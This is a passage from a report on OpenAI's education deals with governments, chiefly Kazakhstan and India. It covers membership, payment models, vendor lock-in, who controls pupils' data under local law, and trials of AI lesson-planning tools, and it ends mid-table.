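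Accounts of the first members differ. OpenAI named eight: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and Italy's Conference of University Rectors (CRUI), an association of universities. The Kazakh science ministry listed six countries, including Singapore, according to *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education*. OpenAI's list is almost certainly right, because The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Joins OpenAI's Education for Countries Initiative* (2026) has the same eight names, and OpenAI welcomed Singapore as a new member only in May. The ministry may have used an early draft of the list that included Singapore.

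The members are doing quite different things, judging by OpenAI's progress report that month:

| Member | What OpenAI reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers |
| Jordan | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have engaged with Siraj, an AI education assistant |
| Kazakhstan | ChatGPT Edu in all 20 regions, with 44,000 active educators in the first month |
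| Slovakia | A ministry team used AI agents to draft new professional standards for teachers |
| Greece | An accelerator picked 21 start-ups from 240 applications |
| Singapore | OpenAI supports tools that the education ministry is building, and runs workshops for teachers |
| Italy's CRUI, Trinidad and Tobago, United Arab Emirates | No results |

The Greek result is about start-ups and Jordan's figures are for a national assistant, so neither can be compared with Kazakhstan's licences. It is also unclear what OpenAI means by "reaches". Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that in March, 7,700 Estonian students had activated accounts in the national programme's learning app, and just under half of them used it each week. OpenAI may have been counting students who were entitled to an account, or students who used ChatGPT Edu outside the app.

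Singapore seems to be the only member to have joined since the launch. OpenAI said in May that it would announce another group later in 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December. Chile signed a memorandum with OpenAI for Countries in November, which OpenAI said covers public administration, civil servants' skills and start-ups. Armenia's state schools have had ChatGPT Edu since the start of the 2026–27 school year through an arrangement between the education ministry and OpenAI, according to PAN.am's *Государственные школы Армении получили доступ к ChatGPT Edu*. However, Armenia is not among the announced members, and India is not a member either.

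### Why teachers come first

OpenAI usually gives teachers the tools and training first, then lets them lead the use of AI in class. University students can have ChatGPT Edu from the start. Secondary pupils begin with small pilots, which OpenAI says it develops with local leaders to make sure they are safe and fit the curriculum.

The company gives two main reasons. First, OpenAI's Valerie Focke told The Astana Times that lesson planning, administration and adapting materials take up hours that teachers could spend with their students. Second, OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, published in November 2026, argues that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable, because somebody has to guide the learning.

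Giving accounts to teachers also has practical advantages that OpenAI stresses less. Teachers are adults, so their accounts raise fewer questions about safety and parental consent. A teacher with four classes of 25 can also give worksheets made with ChatGPT to 100 pupils, none of whom needs an account.

Focke also argued for large deployments, saying that "tinkering with AI in small pockets" would not transform an education system. She is probably right that a few enthusiastic schools cannot change a country's teaching. But a small trial with a comparison group is a much cheaper way to find out whether ChatGPT helps, and a country that starts with 165,000 licences has less chance to learn from one before committing. OpenAI does start with pilots for secondary pupils.

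### The "capability overhang"

OpenAI says it aims to close the "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) divides the problem into access, which means having the tool, and agency, which means having the ability and incentive to use it for real work. On this view, a teacher who has a licence but uses ChatGPT only to find synonyms has access but little agency, and training should help her more than a second licence for her school.

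The company measured the gap among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month consumer plan. It counted reasoning tokens, the fragments of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber. Among more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones.

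These numbers are weak evidence that most people are missing out. The heaviest users of almost anything, from libraries to gyms, use it several times as much as the median person. A teacher who has ChatGPT write a short quiz every morning would count as a shallow user, though the quiz may be all she needs. OpenAI acknowledges that the country comparison has another problem, because $20 is a lot of money in poorer countries and subscribers there may be unusually keen. This could help explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam ranked highest.

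The measure also does not cover schools. Still, the basic idea is sensible, and it fits the Amanat survey, in which AI was Kazakh teachers' most popular subject for further training. Osborne made education the starting point of the plan. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he wrote that governments increasingly treat AI as "essential education infrastructure" because employers want workers who can use it.

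The aim also suits OpenAI's business, because people use more of what the company sells when they move from short questions to long, multi-step tasks.

### Four ways of paying

| Who pays | Example | Who chooses ChatGPT | Who bears the cost at renewal | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private sponsor | Kazakhstan | The ministries and Freedom, with OpenAI | Freedom, or the state if Freedom stops | Freedom can stop paying; the ministries can end the rollout |
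| OpenAI | India's free licences | OpenAI and its Indian partners | The user, or a college that buys ChatGPT Edu | Each user or college |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teachers in the United States | School districts and teachers | Not announced for the period after June 2028 | Each district or teacher |
| A university | Tartu, Estonia | The university, then each department that orders a licence | The same departments | The university or any department |
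| A public programme | Secondary schools in Estonia | The AI Leap programme and the education ministry | Probably AI Leap | AI Leap and the ministry |

In Kazakhstan, renewal depends on both Freedom's finances and whether teachers like the product. Teachers who don't want to use their ChatGPT licence cannot exchange it for a subscription to another assistant.

The half million licences pledged in India had a short free period, but American schools have a longer one. By August 2026 OpenAI was working with more than 100 school organisations in 30 states to give over 300,000 educators and staff free access and training, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI expands free ChatGPT for Teachers to 55 school systems*. OpenAI can wait until 2028 before charging any of them. The schools can leave at any time without losing a fee, but in the meantime they may get used to an assistant they haven't budgeted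 for.

The University of Tartu's one-year agreement runs from 5 December 2025 to 5 December 2026. Employees who want a licence must name a funding source and the person responsible for it, according to the university's *ChatGPT Education*. A department therefore has to choose ChatGPT over something else it could buy. The university's IT department was to consider renewal and alternatives before the agreement ended, but the outcome does not seem to be public. Staff who prefer not to pay can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the university provides free to all staff and students.

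Tartu's arrangement is the best of the four for finding out whether people value ChatGPT, but it provides the least equal access. A well-funded laboratory can buy licences for everyone, while a small humanities department may have to choose between licences and conference travel.

AI Leap, the national programme behind ChatGPT Edu in Estonia's secondary schools, had a budget of €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026, according to *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout*. It is unclear how much of this the state contributes and how much goes to OpenAI. Estonia probably pays OpenAI something, since the company advertised "cost-effective pricing" when it announced the rollout. The initial budget comes to about €139 for each of the 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers in the first phase, but some of it presumably pays for training and staff.

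Armenia would be the more useful comparison for Kazakhstan, because its state schools also reach ChatGPT Edu through a button on an existing education platform. It is not publicly known whether the Armenian state, a donor or OpenAI pays for it.

### From free access to paid contracts

Supplying ChatGPT to teachers can help OpenAI win long-term customers. A teacher gets ChatGPT free or through a sponsor, makes a habit of using it, takes a course built around it and stores useful material in it. When the free period ends, she or her school has a reason to keep it. Her students may also want it at university and at work.

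OpenAI has been fairly open about wanting a larger business. In October 2026 Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, said the company wanted to connect its consumer, enterprise and developer businesses in India, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). He also said advertising could help pay for the free tier, so OpenAI could earn money from people who never subscribe.

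The certificates strengthen the link between school and work, since OpenAI presents them as a way to show employers that someone can use AI effectively. They may teach skills that work in any assistant, but students who earn a ChatGPT-based certificate have practised on one company's product.

A renewal bill may depend more on use than on the number of licences. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that the state's agencies can now have ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user and half-price usage. If Freedom had similar terms, it would pay nothing for licences that Kazakh teachers never opened, and its bill would rise as teachers used ChatGPT more.

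The University of Tartu's basic licence includes ordinary chat, web search and custom GPTs. Reasoning models and several other features require an extra fee and use credits. A message to the GPT-5.2 Thinking model uses 10 credits, and a Deep Research task, which searches at length and produces a written report, uses 50. The university keeps these features off by default. OpenAI wants people to use such features more to close the capability overhang.

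Education ministries are used to buying textbooks once and using them for years, so they could be unprepared for bills of this kind. The World Bank's *Budgeting for AI in education* advises ministries to plan for recurring costs that vary with use, as well as for training, maintenance and connections to other systems. It warns that such costs can strain poorer countries' budgets unpredictably.

There is little evidence that free use leads institutions to pay. The clearest case of a growing contract is the University of California, but its campuses had already been paying for ChatGPT Edu licences and credits separately since 2024. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the university announced a central one-year agreement in November 2026, covering more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff at $1.2 million a year. Leaders of the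 academic staff had asked for a delay because they thought the consultation was too short.

That price is about $2.12 a year for each eligible person, or 18 cents a month. At the same rate, Kazakhstan's 165,000 licences would cost roughly $350,000 a year, compared with the $9 million they would cost at ChatGPT Go's launch price. The comparison is rough, since many eligible Californians will never sign in and the university may pay extra for heavy use. But it suggests that the true Kazakh price could be far below the consumer price, and that OpenAI currently cares more about getting into universities than about earning much from them.

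There is less evidence of conversion from free to paid use in India. OpenAI announced its ChatGPT Edu partnerships there after the free licences, but the institutions that got Edu do not seem to be the colleges that AICTE was to choose. The general public's free year of ChatGPT Go began to run out in November 2026, and OpenAI has apparently not published how many people became paying subscribers. It is too early to judge conversion in American schools or Kazakhstan.

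### How hard would it be to leave?

In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Tom Smith (2026) argues against relying on one supplier. Once a university picks a platform, staff build their routines around it, students learn through it, and departments make assistants inside it. The university then connects its other systems, and AI agents may begin to act across them. By that point, changing supplier means taking apart much of how the university works.

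Smith thinks buying commercial AI can be safer and fairer than leaving everyone to their own consumer accounts, but he wants universities to control the logins, data access and rules of use so that they can replace the underlying model. UNSW Sydney is taking a similar approach, giving ChatGPT Edu to more than 80,000 students and staff while it develops an environment with several companies' models. Education ministers at a UNESCO meeting in September 2026 made similar demands, including data that schools can move and attention to the total cost before adopting a system.

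Serious Insights, a technology commentary site, warns that Education for Countries may lead a government to confuse one vendor's product plans with its own strategy for digital learning. OpenAI supplies the assistant, helps train teachers, issues certificates and takes part in research on whether the program works. Kazakhstan has accepted much of this package.

OpenAI has given governments better advice on buying AI than one might expect from a supplier. In November 2026 it advised them to count full costs and to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto, according to a Korean summary of the company's report, 박정환 (2026), *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. It also stated that account activation, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. By that standard, most of what OpenAI reported about Kazakhstan in May, including the finding that nine in ten surveyed educators called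 ChatGPT Edu useful for work, is little evidence of what pupils learned.

OpenAI does not require countries to use only its products. Singapore's education ministry says it has been exploring AI tools from different partners. Greece set its own rules for AI in secondary schools in May 2026. They make participation voluntary for schools, require supervision by trained teachers and an AI coordinator in each school, and forbid fully automated grading decisions. Rules like these would still apply if Greece replaced ChatGPT with another assistant.

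But a government could follow all of this advice and still find it expensive to leave. What matters is which parts of the work can move:

| What a school has built up | How easily it moves to another assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompts and finished worksheets | Easily, by copying them |
| Teachers' general skill with AI | Mostly, since all chat assistants take ordinary language |
| Custom GPTs, projects and plugins | Partly; staff can reuse the instructions and files but have to set them up again |
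| Saved conversations | With difficulty, unless teachers exported or copied the useful ones |
| Logins and links to school software | Only with technical work by the platform's owner |
| National guidance and courses that refer to ChatGPT | Only after somebody rewrites them |

Switching to a rival assistant would be a small burden for an individual teacher. Suppose each of the 100,000 Kazakh educators outside universities who have a licence needed three hours to learn the new assistant and copy over useful prompts. That would total 300,000 hours, but Estonian teachers in AI Leap's first-year survey estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, 박정환 reports. At that rate, each teacher would recover the three hours in less than two weeks.

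OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, so a school that built dozens of GPTs will have to rebuild some of its work even if it stays with OpenAI. Tartu tells its staff to keep copies of important instructions and teaching materials elsewhere, because ChatGPT may not store them permanently and the licence has an end date. Kazakh and Indian institutions could easily give the same advice now.

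The institutional obstacles to switching assistants are more serious. Kazakhstan's teachers reach ChatGPT Edu through BilimClass, which could in principle become the kind of layer Smith recommends, because Bilim Group could keep the same logins and connect them to another model. But the ministries do not own BilimClass, and Freedom, which pays for ChatGPT, is a principal participant in Bilim Group. A ministry that wanted to change assistants would need the cooperation of companies that may prefer the existing one.

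The main danger is therefore that nobody will have the money, authority or technical preparation to move teachers to another assistant, rather than that teachers will be unable to use one. Kazakhstan could reduce this risk by testing a second assistant with a few thousand teachers before Freedom's three years are over. That would give the ministries a fair comparison and probably a better price.

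### Rivals in Kazakhstan and India

OpenAI has competitors in both countries' schools. Schools in Almaty, Kazakhstan, already use Google's Gemini and NotebookLM. NotebookLM answers questions using documents that the user uploads, so a history teacher can upload a chapter and have it make a study guide. The city's schools also have free access to 6,500 electronic textbooks that use AI, according to Тихонова.

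WONK, a Kazakh company, is a much smaller competitor. In June 2026, its platform had about 20,000 users across 33 educational institutions, including teachers, pupils, parents and school managers, according to Kazinform's *Казахстанские школы тестируют ИИ на практике* (2026). The schools ranged from Astana and Almaty to villages in the Turkistan and Kyzylorda regions. WONK offers an AI tutor and automatic timetabling. ChatGPT Edu is more general, so some schools may want both.

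A local platform can fit the Kazakh curriculum and school records more closely, but its AI has to keep up with that of much larger companies. It could build on one of their models. If it chose OpenAI's, OpenAI might lose the school as a direct customer but still earn money from the platform through its API. The national platform in the rural pilot is another option, one that should give the state more control.

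AI companies have mostly competed in India by offering free subscriptions. In July 2025, a month before the Learning Accelerator, Google offered Indian students aged 18 and over a free year of its AI Pro plan. That October, it agreed with Reliance Jio, the country's largest mobile operator, to give eligible Jio customers 18 months of the same plan. Perplexity, an AI search company, offered a free year of its Pro plan to customers of Airtel, Jio's main rival. A college lecturer could therefore have received one premium assistant through her phone company and another through OpenAI's public offer, without going through AICTE.

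These offers make it harder for OpenAI to turn free users into paying ones. When a free year of ChatGPT Go ends, an Indian user can move to Gemini or to ChatGPT's own Free plan. Google is also competing for institutions. For example, it has an agreement with Bihar to train teachers.

Part of OpenAI's approach is to adapt ChatGPT to local conditions. Raji said in October that the company was exploring a distinct version for India, with an emphasis on voice, Android phones and reliability on intermittent internet connections. He also said that the number of people using ChatGPT in India had doubled in a year. A version that works on a cheap phone with a weak signal would be more useful to a village teacher than another free year of the current version, though OpenAI has not announced a release date.

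## Who controls the data that teachers and pupils enter?

Kazakhstan's teachers have ChatGPT Edu, while OpenAI promised ChatGPT Go to India's technical colleges. The organisation that runs an Edu workspace controls most of what its teachers enter there, whereas a teacher with Go controls her own conversations under OpenAI's consumer terms and her college has no control over them. By default OpenAI does not train its models on Edu conversations, but it may train them on Go conversations unless the user opts out. Neither programme seems to have published a data agreement or a privacy risk assessment, and it is unclear who runs the Kazakh workspaces.

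### What happens to thirty essays

If a teacher pastes essays by thirty 14-year-olds, with their names, into ChatGPT and asks for feedback on each, the text goes to OpenAI's servers, where a model generates the comments. OpenAI then saves the essays and comments as a conversation.

| | ChatGPT Edu | ChatGPT Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can open the conversation** | The teacher, and administrators with the right permissions | The teacher |
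| **Model training** | No, unless the organisation opts in | Yes, unless the teacher opts out |
| **How long OpenAI keeps it** | Until the teacher deletes it or the organisation's time limit expires | Until the teacher deletes it |
| **Advertisements** | None | Possible for adults |
| **Storage** | In a region the organisation chooses, if it is eligible | In the United States or other countries where OpenAI or its suppliers have servers |

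ChatGPT Edu administrators may be able to read, export and delete a teacher's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. Conversations are not shared with OpenAI for training by default, but administrators can agree to share them, so the teacher depends on her organisation to keep that default. Her account is covered by the organisation's agreement with OpenAI rather than the consumer privacy policy, and she has to ask an administrator for a copy of that agreement.

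OpenAI has some access too. Its standard business contract of May 2025 allows it to use customers' content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The July 2026 terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI enterprise privacy* also allow it to run any business data through automated safety tools, partly to understand how people use its services. Understanding use is a broader purpose than preventing abuse, and a ministry could reasonably ask what it involves.

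On Go, the teacher can turn training off, but this protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). If she finds the setting in March, the essays she pasted in September may already be in a training set. OpenAI tries to reduce the amount of personal information in that data but may not remove all of it. The chance that a future model will repeat a particular pupil's essay is probably small, but the school cannot check. OpenAI's separate privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States also allows training by default, according to ConductAtlas.

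Go also includes advertising. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use Go subscribers' personal data to personalise advertisements, subject to their settings. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that conversations stay private.

On either plan, deleting the conversation may not delete the essays. OpenAI schedules a deleted conversation for removal from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the text for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the user's identity. But if the teacher uploaded the essays as a file, ChatGPT may have saved the file separately, and deleting the conversation does not delete that file, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A file she loaded into a custom GPT stays until she deletes the GPT.

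An organisation with ChatGPT Edu can limit how long chats are kept across its whole workspace. OpenAI's training site lists 90 days as the shortest limit for Enterprise, and the minimum for Edu may be the same. Without a limit, a teacher who pastes in essays from a class of 30 four times a year will have 120 essays in her account after one year.

The difference is clearest when a parent asks the school to delete a child's essay. An administrator may be able to find and delete it in ChatGPT Edu, but with ChatGPT Go the head teacher has to ask the class teacher to delete it and trust that it was done.

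The teacher could avoid much of the problem by removing the names. ChatGPT can comment on an argument or correct a sentence without them, so she could number the essays from 1 to 30 and keep the list of matching names on paper. In a small village, an essay about a father's illness might still identify the child.

### Who runs the Kazakh workspaces?

Under OpenAI's standard contract, the customer is responsible for whatever its users enter and must have the right to send it. If Kazakhstan's main agreement follows that contract, the customer could be Freedom Holding or Bilim Group. Either would be a private company with administrator rights over the conversations of teachers it does not employ. Alternatively, each university or region may have its own workspace. The ministries could clarify this by naming the administrators.

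A data agreement probably exists, because OpenAI's standard contract includes a data processing addendum, which sets out how the company handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The Government of Kazakhstan promised "data privacy" when it announced the memorandum, but it did not mention such an agreement or an impact assessment, or say where the data would be stored. An impact assessment would list the data that teachers are likely to enter, what could go wrong and who must prevent it. The ministries could publish one without revealing the contract price.

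According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, eligible Edu customers can store their conversations at no extra cost in one of ten regions, which include India but not Kazakhstan. Kazakh teachers' conversations are therefore stored abroad unless OpenAI has made a special arrangement. An Indian university can keep its conversations in India, but OpenAI may still process them elsewhere, because it guarantees local processing only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Administrators of both programmes could find out where conversations are stored in minutes by checking the region in their workspace settings.

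Hackers broke into BilimClass, the platform through which teachers in Kazakhstan reach ChatGPT Edu, on the last weekend of November 2026. They got into an internal translation service and changed the names of school subjects in pupils' digital planners, replacing one with a warning not to trust BilimClass (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kazakh education platform has 2nd cyberattack, this time aimed at students*). On 30 November the company said it had found no evidence of stolen user data. Two days later it warned users of a possible leak and said it was still investigating (Гринько, 2026, *BilimClass сообщила о возможной утечке данных*).

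Neither report mentions ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI stores the conversations, so a copy of BilimClass's own records would not normally contain the thirty essays. Stolen logins would be more worrying, since they might also give access to a teacher's ChatGPT account.

Kazakh schools had weaknesses in data protection before any of them used AI. In September 2026, prosecutors in Semey found the personal data of more than 4,000 school staff and pupils publicly available on school websites, according to Караван's *Персональные данные более 4 тысяч работников и учащихся оказались в открытом доступе* (2026). Гринько reports that a security incident at Platonus, a system for universities, had affected eight institutions by 1 December. A well-protected ChatGPT workspace might be safer than some of the places where schools already keep pupils' records.

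### Kazakh law

Kazakhstan's main privacy law is the 2013 Law on Personal Data and Their Protection. Organisations generally need consent to collect and use personal data, and a parent or other legal representative gives consent for a child. The law also requires organisations to keep personal data in a database inside Kazakhstan. They can also transfer it abroad under certain conditions, such as adequate protection in the receiving country or the person's consent.

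Whether a teacher may put the thirty essays into ChatGPT depends largely on what the parents signed. A form that lets the school keep marks and addresses may not cover sending a child's writing to an American company. The ministries could reduce the uncertainty by giving schools a standard consent form or telling teachers never to enter pupils' names.

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires providers to tell people when a product or service uses AI, but it has less bearing on who controls the data. Schools still have to follow the personal data law when they enter pupils' work.

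Tokayev's decree of May 2026 instructs the government to strengthen the protection of personal data in secondary education, according to Kupbayeva's *Major innovation in Kazakhstan's schools*. Neither that report nor the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakh President signs decree on introducing AI into secondary education system* describes the measures. A useful first measure would be a short list of what teachers may not paste into a chatbot, such as health information and home addresses.

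### The National Educational Platform

The most serious public dispute over Kazakh pupils' data concerns the National Educational Database, not ChatGPT. In January 2025 the state put Kazakhtelecom in charge of the database for five years. *Дети по тарифу*, an investigation by Киселёв (2026) for the newspaper *Время*, reports that there was no tender and that the parties signed the contract 15 days after the company applied. Kazakhtelecom has since built a platform called OQU on the database and is offering it to schools.

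The database has about 70 links to other state systems. A child's record can include a photograph, relatives, address and vaccinations, as well as entries from psychiatric, drug treatment and tuberculosis registers. The database combines information that agencies already held separately, so a leak or an improper search could reveal far more about a child than thirty essays would.

Kazakhtelecom wrote to all 20 regional governments offering to connect their schools and colleges for 375,000 tenge (about $825) a month each, before tax. If all 8,811 signed up, which may not happen, it would cost 39.6 billion tenge (about $87 million) a year, nearly ten times what Kazakhstan's ChatGPT licences would cost at the Go price. Киселёв also asks whether the state would pay twice, because the Ministry of Education told him that a state company already maintains the database with public money.

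The price includes a system for detecting suicidal intentions, violence and bullying. It could help a child in danger, but a false alarm might stay on a pupil's record for years. Kazakhtelecom's presentation does not cover who would see the entries or how anyone would correct a mistake.

OQU was due to be fully running in December 2025, but its security test is planned for May 2029. Schools were already enrolling first-graders through OQU in the summer of 2026. The old database, which Kazakhtelecom is rebuilding, has a certificate from 2022. Киселёв argues that the law requires a successful test before launch.

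The official replies left most of this unanswered. Kazakhtelecom told the newspaper that it processes the data with parents' consent, invests its own money and treats its earnings as a trade secret. It also said that OQU is part of the state database. Questions about selling access and about the company's income went unanswered because of a confidentiality clause in the contract. The AI ministry referred the reporter to the Ministry of Education. No fuller public reply seems to have appeared by early December.

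The government had defended the project in a statement on primeminister.kz on 19 September, before the article appeared. It said the updated system had taken more than 490,000 applications for first grade and handled the admission of over 220,000 college students. It also expected the platform to cut public spending considerably. The application and admission services are convenient for parents, but the statement did not cover security testing or the terms of Kazakhtelecom's contract.

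Киселёв's tone is mocking, and his cost estimate is a maximum. The missing security test and the secret contract are stronger criticisms, because officials' answers did not resolve either concern.

The database has no known connection to ChatGPT Edu, although Kazakhtelecom also signed the memorandum with OpenAI. The dispute is relevant to the ChatGPT project because the government has twice relied on private contracts that parents cannot read, and it let schools start using OQU before the planned security test.

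### Indian law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act dates from 2023, but most of its duties are not yet in force. The government issued the rules in November 2025 and set up the Data Protection Board at once. Provisions on consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent, take effect one year after the rules. The main duties, including those on children's data, take effect after 18 months, in May 2027, well after OpenAI's six-month licences were due to expire.

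The Act counts everyone under 18 as a child, which includes nearly all school pupils and some first-year students at technical colleges. An organisation will need verifiable consent from a parent before it uses a child's data. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour or aim advertisements at them. Breaking these rules can bring a penalty of up to 2 billion rupees, or about $23 million.

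Schools are partly exempt and may track pupils and monitor their behaviour for their own educational activities or for the children's safety. It is unclear whether the exemption covers asking an outside chatbot for feedback on essays, so a cautious school would get the parents' consent.

Consent under the Act must also be for a specific purpose, which makes Go the riskier plan for schools. Parents who agree to feedback on an essay have not agreed to let OpenAI train a model on it. The school would have to make sure every teacher had switched training off, without being able to view the accounts as an administrator. Teachers at Delhi Public School Bangalore North, who got free access to Go, would face this problem if they pasted in pupils' work. The Act does not generally require data to be stored in India, although the government can restrict transfers to particular countries.

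Until May 2027, schools mainly have to follow older rules under the Information Technology Act. Those rules focus on sensitive data such as passwords, bank details and medical records, so they would not cover most of the thirty essays.

OpenAI's contracts also limit what schools may enter. An undated version of the *Business terms* forbids customers from sending personal information about children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent if that differs. The standard contract of May 2025 leaves out that ban but requires parental consent before minors use the service. A primary school teacher would need to know which version her school had signed before pasting in a ten-year-old's essay with the pupil's name on it.

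## Do AI assistants help teachers and pupils?

AI assistants probably save teachers some time. In two randomised trials in England, teachers who used one spent between a quarter and a third less time preparing lessons, or 25 to 50 minutes a week. Pupils tend to learn more when a chatbot explains the work to them, but can learn less when it does the work for them. None of this evidence comes from OpenAI's programmes in Kazakhstan and India, and neither programme appears to have published results on teachers' time or pupils' learning by early December 2026.

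### Evaluation in the two programmes

When the Government of Kazakhstan announced the memorandum in November 2025, it wrote that ChatGPT Edu could save teachers time by taking over administrative tasks. OpenAI's Valerie Focke went further, telling The Astana Times that the company was "in a position to deliver net positive learning outcomes", but she did not cite a study.

The closest thing to an evaluation in Kazakhstan is a university training programme that began on 17 April 2026, in which lecturers and researchers learn to build their own assistants on ChatGPT Edu. El.kz's *Teachers lose effectiveness when ignore AI, Kazakh Ministry of Science* reports that the science minister, Sayasat Nurbek, said the programme would also measure the effect on the quality of learning, and that his ministry plans to revise teaching methods based on the results. The article calls this an experiment but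 does not mention a comparison group, a test or a date for the results. In June, Focke listed "impact assessment" as part of OpenAI's work in Kazakhstan, according to gov.kz, which gave no details.

A comparison group would be hard to find in universities, which have more licences than lecturers. Schools would be much better, since fewer than one in five teachers outside universities can have a licence. If the Ministry of Education gets its second batch of 100,000 licences, it could allocate them by lottery among the teachers who want them. Those who missed out would form a comparison group at almost no extra cost. The ministry could ask both groups to record their preparation time for a few weeks, and compare their pupils' test results a year later.

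In India, IIT Madras is to use $500,000 from OpenAI for long-term studies of how AI can improve learning and encourage new teaching methods, drawing on cognitive neuroscience. OpenAI did not announce the number or age of the learners, the comparison group or the end date. There do not seem to be any results yet, but a study that started in early 2026 and followed pupils for a full school year would still be running.

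The money is enough for a serious trial. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time...* reports that a similar sum, £433,589, paid for a ten-week trial of Aila in 86 English schools. Research should cost less in India.

The research's independence is a bigger worry, because OpenAI pays for it and will use the findings to develop its products. OpenAI promised that IIT Madras's findings would be "shared openly", which is good, but it is unclear who decides when to publish, or whether OpenAI can hold back a bad result. OpenAI itself advises governments to deny suppliers such a veto. The research question also slightly favours the product, because asking how AI can improve learning assumes that it can. A ministry needs to know whether pupils learn more with ChatGPT than they would have learned in the same time without it.

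### Teachers' time

Aila, the tool in the English trial, is a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lesson materials. In autumn 2025 researchers randomly assigned teachers of children aged about 7 to 11 either to use Aila or to avoid it for ten weeks. The Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons and materials, roughly 49 minutes less than the other group's 3.3 hours. Independent assessors found that the Aila group's materials were no worse.

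Both groups could use other AI tools, including ChatGPT, as ordinary teachers can. The 49 minutes are therefore in addition to any time those tools were already saving them.

The saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used Aila. About a fifth of the group never opened it. In an average week teachers used it for around 7 per cent of lessons, and use fell over the ten weeks. A teacher with 25 lessons a week would have planned fewer than two of them with Aila, so each would have had to save nearly half an hour. That is possible, because Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which takes the longest. But teachers recorded the times in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some may have written down shorter times because they expected Aila to help.

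An earlier trial tested ChatGPT itself, with 259 teachers in 68 English secondary schools. In 34 of the schools, 129 teachers used ChatGPT with a guide on using it well, while the other teachers avoided generative AI. The ChatGPT group cut its planning time by 31 per cent, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers' planning time?*, published in December 2024. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* explains that researchers compared the two groups in weeks 6 to 10 and had samples of the lessons ranked for quality.

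The saving was only about 25 minutes a week. The trial covered just science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, or around five hours of teaching a week, according to *AI – help or hindrance?* by the evaluators, the National Foundation for Educational Research. The saving may not grow in proportion to teaching hours. At the same rate, someone who teaches 20 hours a week would save 100 minutes, but the Aila trial, which covered all subjects, found half that.

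Teachers' own estimates are higher. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a lesson-planning assistant for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. The assistant works in English and Kannada, the state's main language. Teachers there reported saving an average of 2.02 hours a week, and the more active users 2.64 hours. Estonian teachers in the AI Leap survey reported saving 1.8 hours.

| | Source of the times | Comparison | Saving per week |
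|---|---|---|---|
| **Aila, England, 2025** | Weekly diaries | Random group without Aila but free to use other AI | 49 minutes |
| **ChatGPT, England, 2024** | Teachers' records in weeks 6 to 10 | Random group without generative AI | 25 minutes, on science for two year groups |
| **Shiksha Copilot, India** | Teachers' reports before and after | The same teachers before they had the tool | 2 hours |
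| **AI Leap, Estonia** | Teachers' estimates in a survey | None | 1.8 hours |

The Indian figure is the most relevant to OpenAI's promise to government schools, but it is also one of the weakest. There was no comparison group, so some or all of the time saved may be due to something other than the assistant, such as a quieter part of the school year. Teachers' answers also varied widely. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 4.1 hours, twice the average. If the answers followed a normal bell curve, about three in ten teachers saved no time or spent longer on planning than before.

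Much of the time teachers saved in Karnataka was on paperwork. They had been writing out lesson plans by hand in a required format, often at home in the evening, and could now submit the assistant's version with small changes. This is a relief for teachers, though the state could save them some of that time by asking for shorter plans.

If Kazakh teachers saved as much time as the English teachers did with Aila, each would gain about 28 hours over a 34-week school year. If a licence cost about $54 a year, the price of ChatGPT Go when it launched in India, each hour saved would cost roughly $2. If only 27 per cent of licence holders use ChatGPT Edu, the share implied by OpenAI's figures for the first month, the cost rises to about $7 an hour. This still looks like reasonable value even if pupils learn nothing extra. However, free ChatGPT can also draft lesson plans, and nearly half of the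 Kazakh teachers in Каринова's survey were already planning lessons with some kind of AI. The value of Freedom's spending therefore depends on how much more time the paid version saves than the free one, which none of these studies measured.

### Pupils' learning

The best-known trial with pupils produced a warning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published as a journal article in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots in maths lessons at a large secondary school in Turkey. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost. Over four 90-minute sessions, some classes practised with a plain version of ChatGPT, some with a version set up as a tutor, and some without AI. All of them then took a test on their own. KQED gives the results, relative to the pupils who had practised without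 AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
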